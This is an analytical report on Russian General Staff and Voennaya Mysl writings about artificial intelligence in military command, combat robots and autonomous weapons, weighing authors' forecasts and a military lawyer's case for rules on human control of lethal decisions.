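# Russian General Staff Center writings on artificial intelligence, robotics and autonomous weapons

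## What is the Center, and who are the authors?

The Center for Military-Strategic Studies (TsVSI in Russian) is a research body of the General Staff of the Russian Armed Forces. Its officers have written on strategy and future war since the last years of the Soviet Union, partly in Voennaya Mysl ("Military Thought"), the Russian Defence Ministry's journal of military theory. The journal also carries articles on artificial intelligence, military robots and autonomous weapons, but most of these seem to come from officers and scholars at other institutes. The two groups are easy to confuse, but researchers at the Center work much closer to the people who draw up Russia's war plans.

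### The General Staff and its research body

The General Staff plans and directs Russia's wars. Waller and Gorenburg (2024), in *The Central Brain of the Russian Armed Forces*, write that it commands the strategic forces directly and oversees the military districts, which direct the conventional forces. In American terms, it does the work of both the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Staff. The president appoints its chief, who since November 2012 has been Valery Gerasimov, also first deputy defence minister. A presidential decree gives the General Staff several tasks that bear on AI: developing the armed forces' control system, organising their communications and "automated control", and planning their supply of weapons. Any new way of commanding troops by software would therefore have to go through the General Staff.

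Waller and Gorenburg place the Center inside the Military Academy of the General Staff, apart from the main directorates that run operations and intelligence. It gives no orders to troops. It may once have been closer to the General Staff's leadership. In *The "Brain" of the Russian Army*, a study for the Conflict Studies Research Centre at Sandhurst, Main (2000) described it as attached to the General Staff and listed the Academy as one of several institutions it worked with.

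According to Main, the Center was founded on 26 January 1985 as the Centre for Operational-Strategic Research. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, then chief of the General Staff, and his deputy Makhmut Gareyev played a large part in creating it. The Soviet forces faced cuts, confrontation with the West was easing, and the leadership wanted a body that could work out what kind of army should remain. Colonel-General V. Korobushin was the first director. In 1991 the Center took its present name, and Lieutenant-General S. Bogdanov became director, serving until 1994. V. Potemkin followed in 1995 and A. Klimenko, the last director Main lists, in 1999.

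Main reproduces a 1997 list of the Center's ten tasks, which include assessing the world military situation, developing nuclear strategy, working on the defence of the country's airspace, setting requirements for the development and use of the armed forces, and coordinating other institutes' research. The list does not include automation or robots. The Center also trained officers for higher degrees, and its staff included ten doctors of science. Its most tangible influence was on official doctrine. Main concludes that its personnel played a very important part in drafting the 1993 and 2000 versions. In 1998, while still director, Potemkin complained of delays in carrying out proposals and of poor cooperation with other research institutes, so even a confirmed Center study was some way from being put into practice.

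### A journal for officers' own views

McDermott (2021), in *Russian Military Thought on the Changing Character of War*, calls Voennaya Mysl the official journal of the General Staff, but its articles are not necessarily official statements. Officers also use the journal to argue, and sometimes to criticize the state of their own profession. McDermott cites a 2005 article in which Vice Admiral Gladyshev and Captain Ivanov called for "fundamentally new approaches" to security problems and, in McDermott's summary, judged that Russian military science had largely lost its power to predict.

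*The Nature and Content of a New-Generation War* (Chekinov and Bogdanov, 2013), the best-known article relevant to this report, illustrates how such articles come about. It contributes to a debate and cites no order or plan as its basis. Chekinov and Bogdanov begin by reviewing what other Russians had recently published. They quote Gerasimov on the changing rules of war and Gareyev's view that struggle without weapons is not war at all, then a newspaper article on cyberwar and a book from the 1990s. They "venture their own viewpoint" only after several pages.

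### Who can be tied to the Center

The 2013 article lists S.G. Chekinov as a reserve colonel and doctor of technical sciences and S.A. Bogdanov as a retired lieutenant-general and doctor of military sciences, but gives no institution for either. Bogdanov is probably the man who directed the Center from 1991 to 1994, since the rank, surname and first initial match. That would make him a former director, which is a weaker link to the Center than being on its staff in 2013. According to Main, that director had moved to a research centre of the Federal Border Guard Service by 2000. Chekinov is usually taken to be a Center author too, but nothing printed with the 2013 article confirms it.

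None of the later authors on AI and robots is confirmed as Center staff. A.V. Serzhantov, A.V. Smolovyi and I.A. Terentyev have the closest link to the Center. Their 2022 article on the military conflicts of the future is part of the published research of the Military Academy of the General Staff, the Center's parent institution. One or more of them may work at the Center, but their link to the Academy does not prove it. V.M. Burenok works elsewhere, as president of the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences.

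The affiliations are unknown for the remaining three groups of co-authors (Protasov, Shirmanov and Radomanov; Stepshin and Anikonov; Galkin, Kolyandra and Stepanov) and two single authors, Safaryan and Glukhov (who makes a legal argument about armed robots). Their papers are evidence of their own views and of what the journal's editors thought fit to print, but those views cannot be attributed to the Center.

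### The forecasts of Chekinov and Bogdanov

Chekinov and Bogdanov wrote 13 articles together in Voennaya Mysl between 2010 and 2017. Thomas's study for the MITRE Corporation, *The Chekinov-Bogdanov Commentaries of 2010-2017* (2020), lists them all and summarises nine. Chekinov and Bogdanov wrote about war as a whole and discussed machines as one part of it.

Writing in 2010, the pair advised Russia to meet a stronger opponent with "asymmetrical" measures, which exploit the differences between the two sides' strengths. They listed targets whose loss an enemy could not accept, including military control systems, power stations, railway hubs and dams. In 2012 they wrote that they expected the opening phase of a war to be decisive. The aggressor, they wrote, would hide its preparations, spread chaos through bribery and subversion, and then strike with electronic and air attacks.

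The 2013 article puts robots into this opening phase. It sets out a sequence:

- Months ahead, the attacker wages an information campaign to demoralise the population and the armed forces of the target country.
- Reconnaissance and subversion follow, under cover of that campaign, to fix the exact position of targets.
- Hours before the first missiles, electronic warfare begins to blind the defender, in what the authors call an "electronic knockdown". It may last up to two days.
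- An air and space operation of several days then strikes command centres, industry, power and water supplies.

During this last stage, the authors write, the defender must expect attack by unpiloted aircraft and by "walking, crawling, leaping, and flying robots" able to fight independently. Robots would also gather intelligence, coordinate different units, repair equipment, build defences, destroy enemy hardware, clear mines and decontaminate ground. In dangerous areas, groups of robots would replace soldiers and conduct operations on their own. Human ground troops would arrive only after most of the defending units are gone.

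The article does not discuss how such a robot would tell a soldier from a civilian, or who would answer for its choice. It is also inconsistent about the human role. A few pages before the passage on robots that fight alone, it describes the key figure on the battlefield as a computer operator who controls "intelligent machines" remotely. The passage on robots cites an article that Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, had published a few months before in the weekly *Voyenno-promyshlennyy kuryer*. The best-known robot forecast connected with the Center therefore draws on Gerasimov's article, so the two texts are not independent evidence.

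The attacker is plainly modelled on the United States. The authors build the sequence from the Gulf War of 1991 and later campaigns by the United States and its allies, and they write throughout of "the aggressor" and its victim. Their advice to Russia comes separately, near the end, and has little to do with robots. They say Russia should first try diplomacy and confidence-building. If that fails, it should deter an attack by showing that its forces are ready, threatening immediate nuclear retaliation, threatening precision strikes on the enemy's nuclear power plants, chemical works and dams, and misleading the enemy about Russian readiness. Robotics for Russia's own use comes up mainly in a quotation from Dmitry Rogozin, then a deputy prime minister, who named it among the new approaches needed to defend so large a country.

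Thomas reads the article differently. He thinks it shows both Russian alarm at American weapons and Russia's plan to answer them, and he urges Western readers to consider a war fought by Russia's rules. The article gives this reading some support. The authors want Russian forces ready to fight new-generation wars in the medium and long term, count "anticipatory operations" among the main ingredients of success, and warn that a country with a defensive doctrine may do badly against a surprise attack. It is fair to infer that they wanted Russia to acquire at least some of the attacker's abilities. But the passage on fighting robots describes what a defender should expect, so the text does not support quoting it as a Russian plan to field them.

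The 2015 articles are harder to divide in this way because they describe war in general. In the January issue, on the art of war, the pair predicted that striking from a distance using information technology would become the main method of fighting. As a result, "differences between strategic, operational, and tactical levels will be obliterated", and the difference between attack and defence would disappear too. The three levels are the traditional steps of military planning, from the whole war through the campaign to the single battle. The reasoning is that a commander who can see and hit any target in real time no longer has to fight through one level to reach the next. The pair also concluded that control systems would have to become more stable and more resistant to interference.

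Gerasimov had already written in 2013 that the same distinctions were "leveling off", and Chekinov and Bogdanov had quoted the sentence that year. In 2015 they turned the trend he had noted into a firm prediction. Their October 2015 article again put remotely piloted vehicles and robots into the opening strikes, now supported by a single system that would combine reconnaissance from space, air and ground and assign targets in real time. They expected the opening period to last about a month.

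By 2017 the authors had switched from the term "new-generation war" to "new-type war". Their last joint article uses the new term twelve times and the old one not at all, although Western militaries had by then devoted entire studies to the old one. By "new-type war" they mean political pressure, sabotage through information, secret services and the stirring up of unrest, which they say the West has practised against Russia since the Second World War. The new term thus takes in non-military methods, whereas the old one had centred on weapons, but the authors still held that armed force remained the main content of war. Thomas suggests that they may have followed Gerasimov, who had used "new-type" since 2013.

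Thomas found nothing by either man after that article, in Voennaya Mysl or in the two other leading Russian journals on land warfare. He also found no explanation for their silence, which began in the year President Putin declared that whoever led in AI would rule the world. The pair therefore took no part in the discussion that followed.

### What a journal article can prove

Chekinov and Bogdanov wrote in 2016 that the conclusions of military strategy become doctrinal views, with the force of law in organising defence, once the country's top leadership has approved them. An article in Voennaya Mysl precedes any such approval, so it can show that an idea was in circulation, how its author argued for it and which words were in fashion, but not that the idea was approved, funded or used.

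McDermott gives theory considerable weight, arguing that the Russian leadership links its study of future war to procurement and force structure. There is precedent for taking the journal seriously, since Andrew Marshall of the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment borrowed ideas directly from Soviet writing in Voennaya Mysl and similar publications when the American debate on a "revolution in military affairs", driven by computers and precision weapons, was beginning. Some forecasts deserve less trust. The same 2013 article that predicts robot attacks also predicts weapons that cause earthquakes, typhoons and lasting heavy rain.

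Reading a large body of texts by a fixed procedure is one way to avoid picking out only the striking passages. Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, did this for Russian and Chinese writing on military AI. They took Russian articles published from 1 January 2014 to 14 October 2024 from the East View database of military and security periodicals, and added articles from foreign policy journals. For context, they used leaders' statements, laws, planning documents and news reports. They coded each reference to AI technology, grouped the codes into broader themes, and condensed the themes into "core assumptions", the shared beliefs about war on which a country's debate rests. They then compared the Russian assumptions with the Chinese ones.

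The method is good at finding what many authors take for granted, and a single eccentric article has little effect on the result. But grouping the themes requires judgement, and a belief may appear in many articles because officers repeat their chief, as Chekinov and Bogdanov did. The period studied also begins a few months after the 2013 article on robots, which is therefore excluded. Puranen and Kukkola warn that the debates "do not entirely align" with how the armed forces and the Defence Ministry prepare for war. While theorists wrote of victory through information, the military kept planning for limited high-technology wars and nuclear deterrence.

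Secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn. Waller and Gorenburg found that Russian military science publications had produced little new public work on the General Staff's operations since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They doubt that outsiders will soon learn how its main command post in Moscow, the National Defence Management Center, has worked during the war. Main judged in 2000 that the General Staff Center's influence on policy could "only be guessed at", and that its published work might be a fraction of what it produced.

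## What do the authors expect AI to do in military command?

The officers and scholars who have written about AI in Voennaya Mysl since 2020 mostly expect it to do staff work. Software would gather and interpret reports, forecast the enemy's next move and draft options for a commander to choose from. They hope this will make command faster. Few of these writers have any known tie to the Center.

### Fixed rules and learning

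An automated command system (ASU in Russian) collects, passes on and processes information for commanders by fixed rules. According to Luzin's *Artificial intelligence in the Russian army*, Soviet engineers developed the first ones in the 1950s alongside the missile programme. Versions for aviation, the navy and the ground forces followed between the 1960s and the 1980s, but only in small numbers, and for two decades after the Soviet collapse the army did not rely on them in its campaigns. Zysk (2023), in *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities*, cites the Don-2N station near Moscow as an example of more ambitious Soviet automation. It detects nuclear warheads automatically, sends the data to missile-defence launchers and offers options for action.

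The most developed ASUs are expert systems, which apply rules that programmers have written from specialists' knowledge. Puranen and Kukkola point out that these systems do not learn. V.M. Burenok, whom they call the leading Russian theorist of military AI, uses learning to distinguish AI from such systems. *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* (Fink, 2021) reviews Burenok's April 2021 article in Voennaya Mysl, which defines AI as a computer's ability to make decisions under significant uncertainty, from mixed and incomplete information, while the situation keeps changing. Burenok also requires the system to teach itself and to reprogram itself for situations that its designers did not provide for.

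Burenok expects military AI to stay as narrow in its tasks as today's automated systems. He does not want a machine with the full range of human abilities, because it would take too much labour to build and would do each job less efficiently. But he still considers true AI immeasurably harder to create than the most complex control system. He complains of a "fashionable tendency" in the Russian media and military writing to call anything with a simple algorithm AI, and thinks this confusion could divert effort from true AI.

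The official definition of AI is looser. According to Zysk, the Russian military dictionary defines it as a set of cybernetic devices that replace human intellectual activity and provide the basis for an automated control system (ASU). Its uses range from recognising information to the "automatic creation and issuing of commands". An old rule-based ASU might count as AI under that definition, so a Russian system described as AI does not necessarily learn.

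Russian authors use "intellectualisation" to mean adding learning and judgement under uncertainty to automated systems. O.V. Maslennikov and three co-authors describe it in the title of a July 2020 article as an important component of the digitalisation of the armed forces. That wording suggests a further stage of a modernisation already under way rather than a new kind of war. Puranen and Kukkola note that Russians do not generally speak of the "intellectualisation of warfare", although what they write is close in substance to Chinese ideas about AI.

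### One report under two systems

Suppose, as an invented illustration, that a drone films eight vehicles near a river crossing at dusk.

Under an automated command system, the drone's operator decides that the vehicles are tanks and types their number, position and time into a standard form. The software checks the form, sends it to headquarters and puts a symbol on the map. One rule ranks tanks near a crossing as a priority target, and another lists the artillery batteries in range. The commander looks at the map, works out what the tanks are probably doing there, and sends an order back through the same network. The system saves the minutes clerks would have spent copying, plotting and calculating, but the commander needs as long as before to think. If the operator mistook lorries for tanks, the mistake reaches everybody quickly, and the software applies its rules as if the report were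 correct. It also won't detect inflatable decoys unless a programmer thought of them.

With AI, the software classifies the vehicles in the video, compares them with intercepted radio traffic and the morning's sightings, and estimates that they are the head of a brigade about to cross. It then drafts three responses with a forecast of losses for each, and the commander picks one. This saves most of the time a staff would have spent on interpretation and planning, where the larger delays usually occur.

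Using AI in command also creates more opportunities for error. The classifier may fail in weather that its training images did not include, or an enemy may have learnt how to fool it. Two sources that appear to confirm each other may both rely on the same mistaken sighting. If the software has continued to learn since the last exercise, officers cannot count on it to behave as it did then. A commander who has only seconds to decide may approve the software's draft without examining it. Luzin says Russian military theorists are also aware that officers may carry out the machine's recommendations as a formality and leave the responsibility to it. Or officers may ignore the system because they believe its designers knew nothing of real combat.

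### Why command is harder than a weapon

Burenok expects algorithms to take over weapons before they take over command, because a weapon has a limited task, while a commander has incomplete information and faces problems that never quite repeat. Burenok concludes that nobody can write algorithms to suit every case, so automation in command is so far "only a tool for preparing the initial information" that a commander uses to make decisions.

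This is a good argument against fixed rules, and it explains why he wants a system that learns. But it is also a problem for software that learns from examples, because past battles can help such software only to the extent that new ones resemble them in some useful way.

Some Russian military researchers make much the same objection. Bendett (2023), in *Russian military debates AI development and use*, reports their view that a neural network learns from a sample limited by what experts know and what manuals and official documents contain. They argue that it will therefore propose nothing beyond that sample and will miss the risky, inventive decisions that people sometimes make under stress. They say a commander's lifetime of experience "does not fit into any computer program in principle".

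The objection is sound for a network that copies experts, but much weaker for one that learns by trial and error in simulated battles, because it can find moves the experts didn't know. How good those moves are depends on how closely the simulation matches the war. Luzin has a broader worry that better simulation would not remove. He thinks that Russia's political elite and the developers of its ASUs share a late Soviet belief that social processes can be fully managed, and that they will try to turn initiative and judgement into algorithms even though neither can be formalised.

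Burenok himself lists five problems that stand between the armed forces and real AI, in Russia and elsewhere:

- putting political, military and psychological knowledge into a form in which a computer can identify threats and work out responses;
- modelling how people reason about combat when their information is of many different kinds;
- dialogue in ordinary language between the system and a specialist, including informal commands given when lives are at risk;
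- planning and controlling combat from stored knowledge and a constant flow of new data on the enemy, the terrain and the weather;
- training the system while it is in use, so that it accumulates skills and generalises from them.

Commercial language models have since made great progress on the third, but the Russian forces have been slow to benefit. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, puts Russian military AI for analysing text at technology readiness levels 1 to 3, the bottom of a nine-step scale, where work is still experimental. Higher-level decision support depends on this kind of AI. Target recognition and guidance for unmanned systems have priority because they are useful at once and the war supplies plenty of data for them. Burenok was therefore right that AI would come to weapons before command. CSIS attributes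 the delay partly to a shortage of certified software and to organisational barriers, which better algorithms alone would not fix.

### The expected gain in speed

Burenok lists uses for AI in nine fields, including reconnaissance, forecasting, logistics, maintenance, cyber operations and propaganda. For headquarters, he describes systems that would assess the situation and help to plan and control combat in real time. They would combine sound, images and electronic signals to identify targets, then assign them to weapons based on what is known of both sides' strength. He writes that AI would set priorities faster, plan the troops' next actions and adjust as the situation changed. He presents most of this as a survey of worldwide trends. Fink's account of it mentions no trial of such a system, and Burenok avoids comparing Russian work with American.

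D.V. Galkin, P.A. Kolyandra and A.V. Stepanov surveyed the state and prospects of military AI in January 2021. Puranen and Kukkola cite them, along with Burenok and others, for the belief that AI changes command, the use of firepower, air defence and electronic warfare all at once. A.N. Stepshin and M.P. Anikonov wrote about new weapons and future wars that December. According to Puranen and Kukkola, Stepshin and Anikonov hold that AI can decide on incomplete information and can decisively affect how quickly and precisely a force understands a situation, commands its troops and fires.

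Numbers are scarce in this debate. The most striking is that AI might make weapon systems five to fifteen times more effective, a figure Puranen and Kukkola take from a 2021 article by V.B. Zarudnitskiy, head of the Military Academy of the General Staff, and from a later article on strike aircraft. They do not explain how the figure was calculated or what "effective" means. It applies to weapons, and no comparable figure supports the expected gain in command.

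A.V. Serzhantov, A.V. Smolovyi and I.A. Terentyev argued in June 2022 that military command needs to become faster. The American research organisation CNA translated their article in a special issue of its newsletter, *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (2022). The authors reason that weapons are becoming more effective and situations change faster, so a commander's mistake does more harm, and sometimes there will be neither time nor means to correct it. Commanders therefore need intelligence earlier. The authors expect networks to join reconnaissance and weapons into single systems, reducing the delay between receiving information and acting on it. They also expect AI to keep decisions accurate at the higher pace, which they call "the reality of tomorrow".

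The first steps of this argument are plausible, but the conclusion does not follow. Errors do more harm in fast operations, which is a reason to want accurate decisions but not evidence that AI would provide them. People also have less time to notice a wrong recommendation when it arrives sooner. As support, the three authors write only that Russian scientists have begun work and that some weapons have elements of AI which could link them to control, reconnaissance and navigation equipment. They name no system and report no test. The same article, published a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine, reports that military experts agree large-scale wars are unlikely before 2030, which gives little reason to trust the authors' forecasts.

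The article mentions AI in only two sentences, but Puranen and Kukkola cite it alongside Stepshin and Anikonov for the much more detailed claim about deciding under uncertainty. A reader who knew the Russian debate only through such group citations would probably overestimate how detailed it is.

Software is only one way to save time. From 2008, Russia reduced its military districts to four and introduced a joint strategic command in each. The Jamestown Foundation's *The Revolution in Russian Military Decision-Making* connects these changes with the same wish for faster decisions. Some delays have little to do with calculation. Luzin mentions the paperwork that still slows classified information, and officers and junior commanders who lack the training to use the systems they have. The military calls this problem "a deep mismatch between the organisational and technical dimensions" of information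 support, and Luzin thinks AI may widen it.

Most of those involved want to keep a person in the decision-making. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, a CNA report by Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues (2021), found a prevalent view that an operator must stay in the decision cycle to avoid unintended military and ethical consequences. Bendett heard the same two years later from Defence Ministry officials, who said that AI should widen a commander's access to information and speed up its processing, while the human makes the final decision. Svod, a Russian battlefield information system, is also meant to support tactical commanders' decisions, according to United24 Media's *Russia Is Rolling Out an AI Command System Called Svod*. The researchers Bendett describes treat setting goals as a human task for now, but expect that people could hand over more of their functions as AI systems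 grow.

### A single information space

All this software would need common data. In May 2022, V.N. Kozichev, V.V. Sukhorutchenko and V.N. Kargin defined a single information space for the armed forces and set out its principles and how to form it. In Puranen and Kukkola's description, AI underpins the shared space, and automated command systems draw on that space for information that is more reliable and closer to real time. The old systems therefore remain in use. In the river example, the headquarters, the artillery and the neighbouring brigade would all see the same eight vehicles at the same moment.

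They would also all see the same mistake. Serzhantov and his co-authors raise another objection, though about an enemy's system. They write that a leader in high technology builds a complex system to command its troops and weapons, and that greater complexity gives an opponent more vulnerable elements to destroy or suppress. A Russian information space would have the same weakness.

Luzin also expects that when everyone in the Russian hierarchy shares one system, junior officers will pass information upwards, and with it the responsibility for decisions, until the centre has more than it can handle. He gives an example from autumn 2020, when the command centre in Moscow directly managed the movement of Russian peacekeepers bound for Nagorno-Karabakh from their base in the Volga region to an airfield. Existing automation tools are also poorly compatible with one another, and for now he expects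 shared information spaces to cover single operations rather than whole campaigns.

Some authors want AI to support decisions at the strategic level. O.K. Gnilomyodov wrote about using it to monitor and assess the military-political situation in April 2023, in the latest Voennaya Mysl article devoted to decision support that Puranen and Kukkola cite. Others would have AI forecast strategic threats or help plan arms procurement. Official interest has continued. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov told a ministry meeting in December 2025 that AI would make decisions more efficient for "commanders and officers at all levels", as TASS reported in *Introduction of AI technologies in military requires special attention* (2025).

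### Deterrence and the opponent's AI

Nuclear deterrence depends on the attacker's belief that the victim can strike back. If a first blow could destroy most of a country's missiles, or kill its leaders and cut their communications, that belief would weaken. Puranen and Kukkola find that Russian writers expect AI to make such strikes possible. It would affect most of the technology involved: early warning, missile defence, long-range precision weapons, cyber attack and the command of nuclear forces.

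In November 2023, A.A. Protasov, A.V. Shirmanov and S.I. Radomanov published an article on AI and the deterrence of a potential aggressor. It is one of six works that Puranen and Kukkola cite for the conclusion that AI offers ways to exploit a rival's vulnerabilities in peacetime and in war, and strengthens a country's forces as a whole. Russia could therefore use AI to deter rivals, but it also has reason to fear other countries' use of it. Which effect is larger would depend on whether AI helps an attacker find missiles and command posts more than it helps the defender hide them, detect the attack and keep transmitting orders. Puranen and Kukkola report no model or calculation that settles this, so the claim about deterrence is a judgement.

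Part of AI's appeal to Zarudnitskiy and others is that a fairly small investment might cancel out a stronger opponent's advantage. They treat AI as a disproportionate factor in the "correlation of forces", the Russian comparison of two sides' overall strength. Zysk also describes a Russian expectation that adversaries with better AI could exploit new vulnerabilities and win a conflict before it had broken out.

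The opponent in these writings is nearly always the United States. Burenok also names China as a competitor but discusses only American programmes. He believes these programmes aim to build weapons that learn, to counter an enemy's autonomous systems, and to add AI to cyber operations and propaganda, including automated searches for material to discredit a country's government. Serzhantov and his co-authors fear what they call behavioural weapons, which would use huge stores of data on people's habits to steer whole societies. They say the United States is preparing these weapons at a National Security Agency data centre in Utah, but the only evidence they give is the centre's size and what they believe its purpose to be.

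Zysk cites that article to support a stronger claim, that AI could upset the strategic balance and threaten Russia's existence. In CNA's translation, its authors do not say this about AI. The dangers they describe are subversion, information warfare, precision strikes, space weapons and the possible use of nuclear weapons. Burenok ends by warning of a danger that does not depend on an opponent. He writes that designers who let a system plan its own behaviour and change its own algorithms are taking themselves and all of humanity down "a very risky path".

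## How much freedom would they give to armed robots?

Russian military authors expect robots to take over much of the fighting, and many want the machines to depend less on an operator. Yet in 2019 specialists on ground robots reported that only a person could decide to open fire. E.A. Glukhov, a military lawyer, asked in Voennaya Mysl in August 2022 what should happen when robots can make that decision. He found no law that requires a person to approve a killing, and he wanted the state to write rules before the technology made them urgent.

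### From remote control to groups of machines

"Robot" has meant different things in these writings. In *Russian Robotics*, a study for the MITRE Corporation, Thomas (2021) quotes a 1991 definition from Voennaya Mysl by A.A. Korabelnikov, which covers both machines that work with a person's direct involvement and those that follow built-in instructions. In 2019 P.A. Dulnev and three co-authors defined a robot in the same journal as a system with AI that "functions independently of a human being". Yet they list the Uran-9 among Russia's robotic strike systems, although it is an armed ground vehicle that operators steer from a distance and so does not meet their definition. A forecast that robots will fill the battlefield may therefore mean only that more vehicles will be operated remotely.

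The authors disagree less about which tasks robots should do. Korabelnikov sorted robots into those for combat, combat support, technical support and logistics. Later authors listed scouting, patrols, mine clearing, radiation surveys, carrying ammunition and evacuating the wounded. Dulnev's group wanted robots to do things that existing weapons could not, but gave priority to better onboard weapons. In 2019, M.A. Moklyakov and A.M. Bylenkov gave unusually specific estimates for the engineer troops. They expected robots to do up to half of the engineers' support work, make dangerous ground tasks 1.6 to 1.8 times more efficient and cut casualties by 30 to 35 percent.

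Dulnev and his co-authors describe three steps towards autonomy. A programmed robot carries out a fixed plan. An adaptive robot adjusts to changes by drawing on a set of known situations. An intelligent robot organises its own actions in real combat, leaving the human with passive control and perhaps some decisions about the whole operation.

In 2017 Dulnev worked out how robots might storm a town. Light robots and drones would scout ahead, and armed drones would destroy mortars and heavy machine guns. Under artillery cover, heavy robots with tank-like armour would then advance and fire directly at the defenders, while other machines cleared paths through the obstacles. Medium and light robots would protect them, cover remote-controlled vehicles carrying explosives to their targets, and then sweep the captured position. Dulnev admitted that the scouting machines could not find underground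 passages or identify mixed minefields in detail. Each type of robot also had its own control system, so the groups would struggle to work together.

A Russian system called Unikum addresses the last problem. It can control ten robots at once, give each a role, send them to good positions and search for targets, but an operator remains responsible for the attack. Dulnev and V.V. Korablin wrote in 2019 that a human using remote control still made the decision to fire.

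Six years later, Burenok (2025) wrote in *Battlefield Robotization* that nobody had yet used robots as a group for real combat tasks in unpredictable surroundings. He proposed building a library of scenarios, which the army would test on ranges and in exercises. The control system would match its orders to the nearest scenario, simulate the fight several times and choose the best plan. This is a sensible way to start, but its weakness is that the problems never quite repeat, as Burenok himself pointed out when he wrote about command.

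### Forecasts and multipliers

The forecasts vary with the kind of machine their authors had in mind:

- In 2016 a round table in the weekly *Nezavisimoye Voyennoye Obozreniye* expected autonomous humanoid robots in the 2020s or 2030s.
- In 2017 S. Popov, writing in the army's own journal, expected robots to make up 30 percent of its weapons and equipment by 2025.
- In April 2020 A.A. Kulakov, A.I. Miroshnichenko and A.P. Telenga published an article on robot design in Voennaya Mysl. Puranen and Kukkola cite it, with the 2016 round table, for the prediction that robots will fight on land, at sea, in the air and in space. The most advanced would be fully autonomous, adaptable, cheap for what they do and hard to manipulate. Puranen and Kukkola give no date for this.
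- In 2022 Glukhov repeated Russian media reports that the armed forces would turn to fully autonomous drones and groups of systems by 2035.
- In 2025 Burenok expected assault units of remotely controlled robots at the front in the "near future".

Autonomous combat robots need another 10 to 15 years, according to Puranen and Kukkola's reading of two articles. D.V. Galkin and A.V. Stepanov wrote about the safety of AI in military systems in Voennaya Mysl in April 2021. In 2023, R.A. Durnev, A.S. Guseva and A.N. Kladukhin argued in the journal of the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences for assessing the risks of AI. Counted from publication, the estimate points to 2031–2036 for the first article and 2033–2038 for the second. If both ranges are right, the expected wait did not shorten in the two years between the articles. Both articles are about danger, so the writers may have been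 more cautious than people selling robots. Puranen and Kukkola also find that Russian authors usually reject the idea of "terminator" androids, and that warnings about the ethics of AI in combat have appeared since the early 2020s.

Some weapons can already fire by themselves. Glukhov points out that the American naval system Aegis normally leaves the decision to an operator but can be set to destroy targets automatically. A missile over open sea is much easier to recognise than a soldier in a ruined street, so the forecast of 10 to 15 years, which runs into the 2030s, makes sense only for machines that can recognise targets in such a street.

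The claim that AI could make weapons five to fifteen times more effective is harder to assess. No known trial or calculation supports Zarudnitskiy's 2021 figure, and the February 2023 article on strike aircraft by O.V. Ermolin, N.P. Zubov and M.V. Fomin may only repeat it. Other estimates are much lower. Glukhov cites American experts who expected units with AI-equipped vehicles to become 2 to 2.5 times more capable, and the Russian engineers' figure was below two.

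How effective a robot appears depends on the measure used. Dulnev's group judged robots partly by how fast they complete a fire task and partly by their chance of hitting the target. A gun that needs one minute per target instead of five, with the same chance of hitting, will hit five times as many targets per hour but use as many shells per hit as before. Planners can't build a force around Zarudnitskiy's number unless they know which measure he used.

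### Glukhov's case for new rules

Glukhov is a colonel of justice, a military legal officer. His article, translated in CNA's *Translations of Russian Military Journal Articles on War, AI, and Autonomy* (2022), starts from Burenok's distinction between automation and AI. Under this distinction, the operator of a robot with true AI sets only the goal. The robot chooses the steps and may rewrite its own program as it learns.

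Glukhov finds that Russian law barely covers armed robots. The national AI strategy of 2019 promises a legal framework by 2030, but he thinks it mainly covers civil matters such as ownership and compensation. International treaties prohibit poison gas, expanding bullets and blinding lasers, but not AI, which came into military use after states had agreed to those treaties. Glukhov concludes that neither international nor Russian law requires a person to pull the trigger or approve a robot's decision to kill.

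He goes further, arguing that nobody can break a rule that does not exist and that the Russian constitution forbids punishing people for acts that were not offences at the time. This overstates the gap in the law, because the general laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians, indiscriminate attacks and attacks on hospitals, whatever the weapon. A commander who deliberately sends a robot to destroy a hospital commits the same crime as one who shells it. The law is much less clear when a robot destroys a hospital and nobody intended or foresaw it.

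Glukhov uses the Western division of human control into three degrees:

- With a human in the loop, the robot finds and selects targets, but only the operator can decide to destroy them.
- With a human on the loop, the robot also makes that decision, while an operator watches and can correct or block it.
- With a human out of the loop, the robot finds, selects and destroys targets without any intervention.

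He presents this as the Western version of a Russian division into robots with a fixed program, robots under an operator's control and robots with AI. The two divisions do not match, because a sea mine follows a fixed rule and contains no AI but kills without anyone's approval, while a very intelligent robot may still wait for permission. Lawmakers would have to choose whether to restrict AI or killing without human approval. The Aegis example adds a practical problem, because its degree of control is a setting and an inspector who examined the weapon in peacetime would not learn how its crew would use it in war.

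Glukhov offers two cases as proof that machines already kill on their own, but neither is well supported. One is his claim that Turkish Kargu-2 drones hunted down rebels in Libya in 2020 without human intervention. The claim stems from a March 2021 report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which said that weapons such as the Kargu-2 had been used against retreating forces of Khalifa Haftar and that their programming let them attack without a data link to an operator. The panel described this ability but did not show that any particular drone had picked its own target, or identify anyone such a drone had killed. The manufacturer denied that the drone could attack without an operator's command.

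The second case is the killing of the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020, which Glukhov attributes to a computer-controlled machine gun acting without a human. The New York Times reported in September 2021, almost a year before his article, that a marksman outside Iran had fired the gun over a satellite link, while AI software corrected the aim for the signal delay and the car's movement. By that account, a human was in the loop. The two examples do not support Glukhov's statement that such killings are already on record, but his legal argument does not depend on them, because the gap in the law exists whether or not such a killing has happened.

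### Defence, disagreement and surrender

Glukhov wants the state to begin work on a set of rules. They would:

- reserve certain important decisions for people;
- name the types of weapon that may never have AI;
- say when AI may act without approval, for example to destroy a missile or drone approaching a command post;
- let an operator reject the AI's proposal, in defined circumstances, without legal penalty;
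- make a system stop its attack at a white flag or raised hands, or when it recognises a wounded soldier or a non-combatant;
- set out the duties of the officers who use AI, and divide liability among the state, the commanders and the manufacturer.

He also wants legislation to cover supervision of what the systems do and limits on who may own them, but he gives no details on most of the topics he lists. He does not name any weapon that should be off limits or say which decisions should be reserved for people.

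The hardest problem for his rules, which he raises himself, is to show how an army can have both the speed and the human judgement he wants. He writes that combat is now so quick, and computers so much better than people at calculation, that "any delay in decision-making can lead to defeat". Yet he will not accept an operator who presses whatever button the AI recommends, like Pavlov's dog "but only with a weapon".

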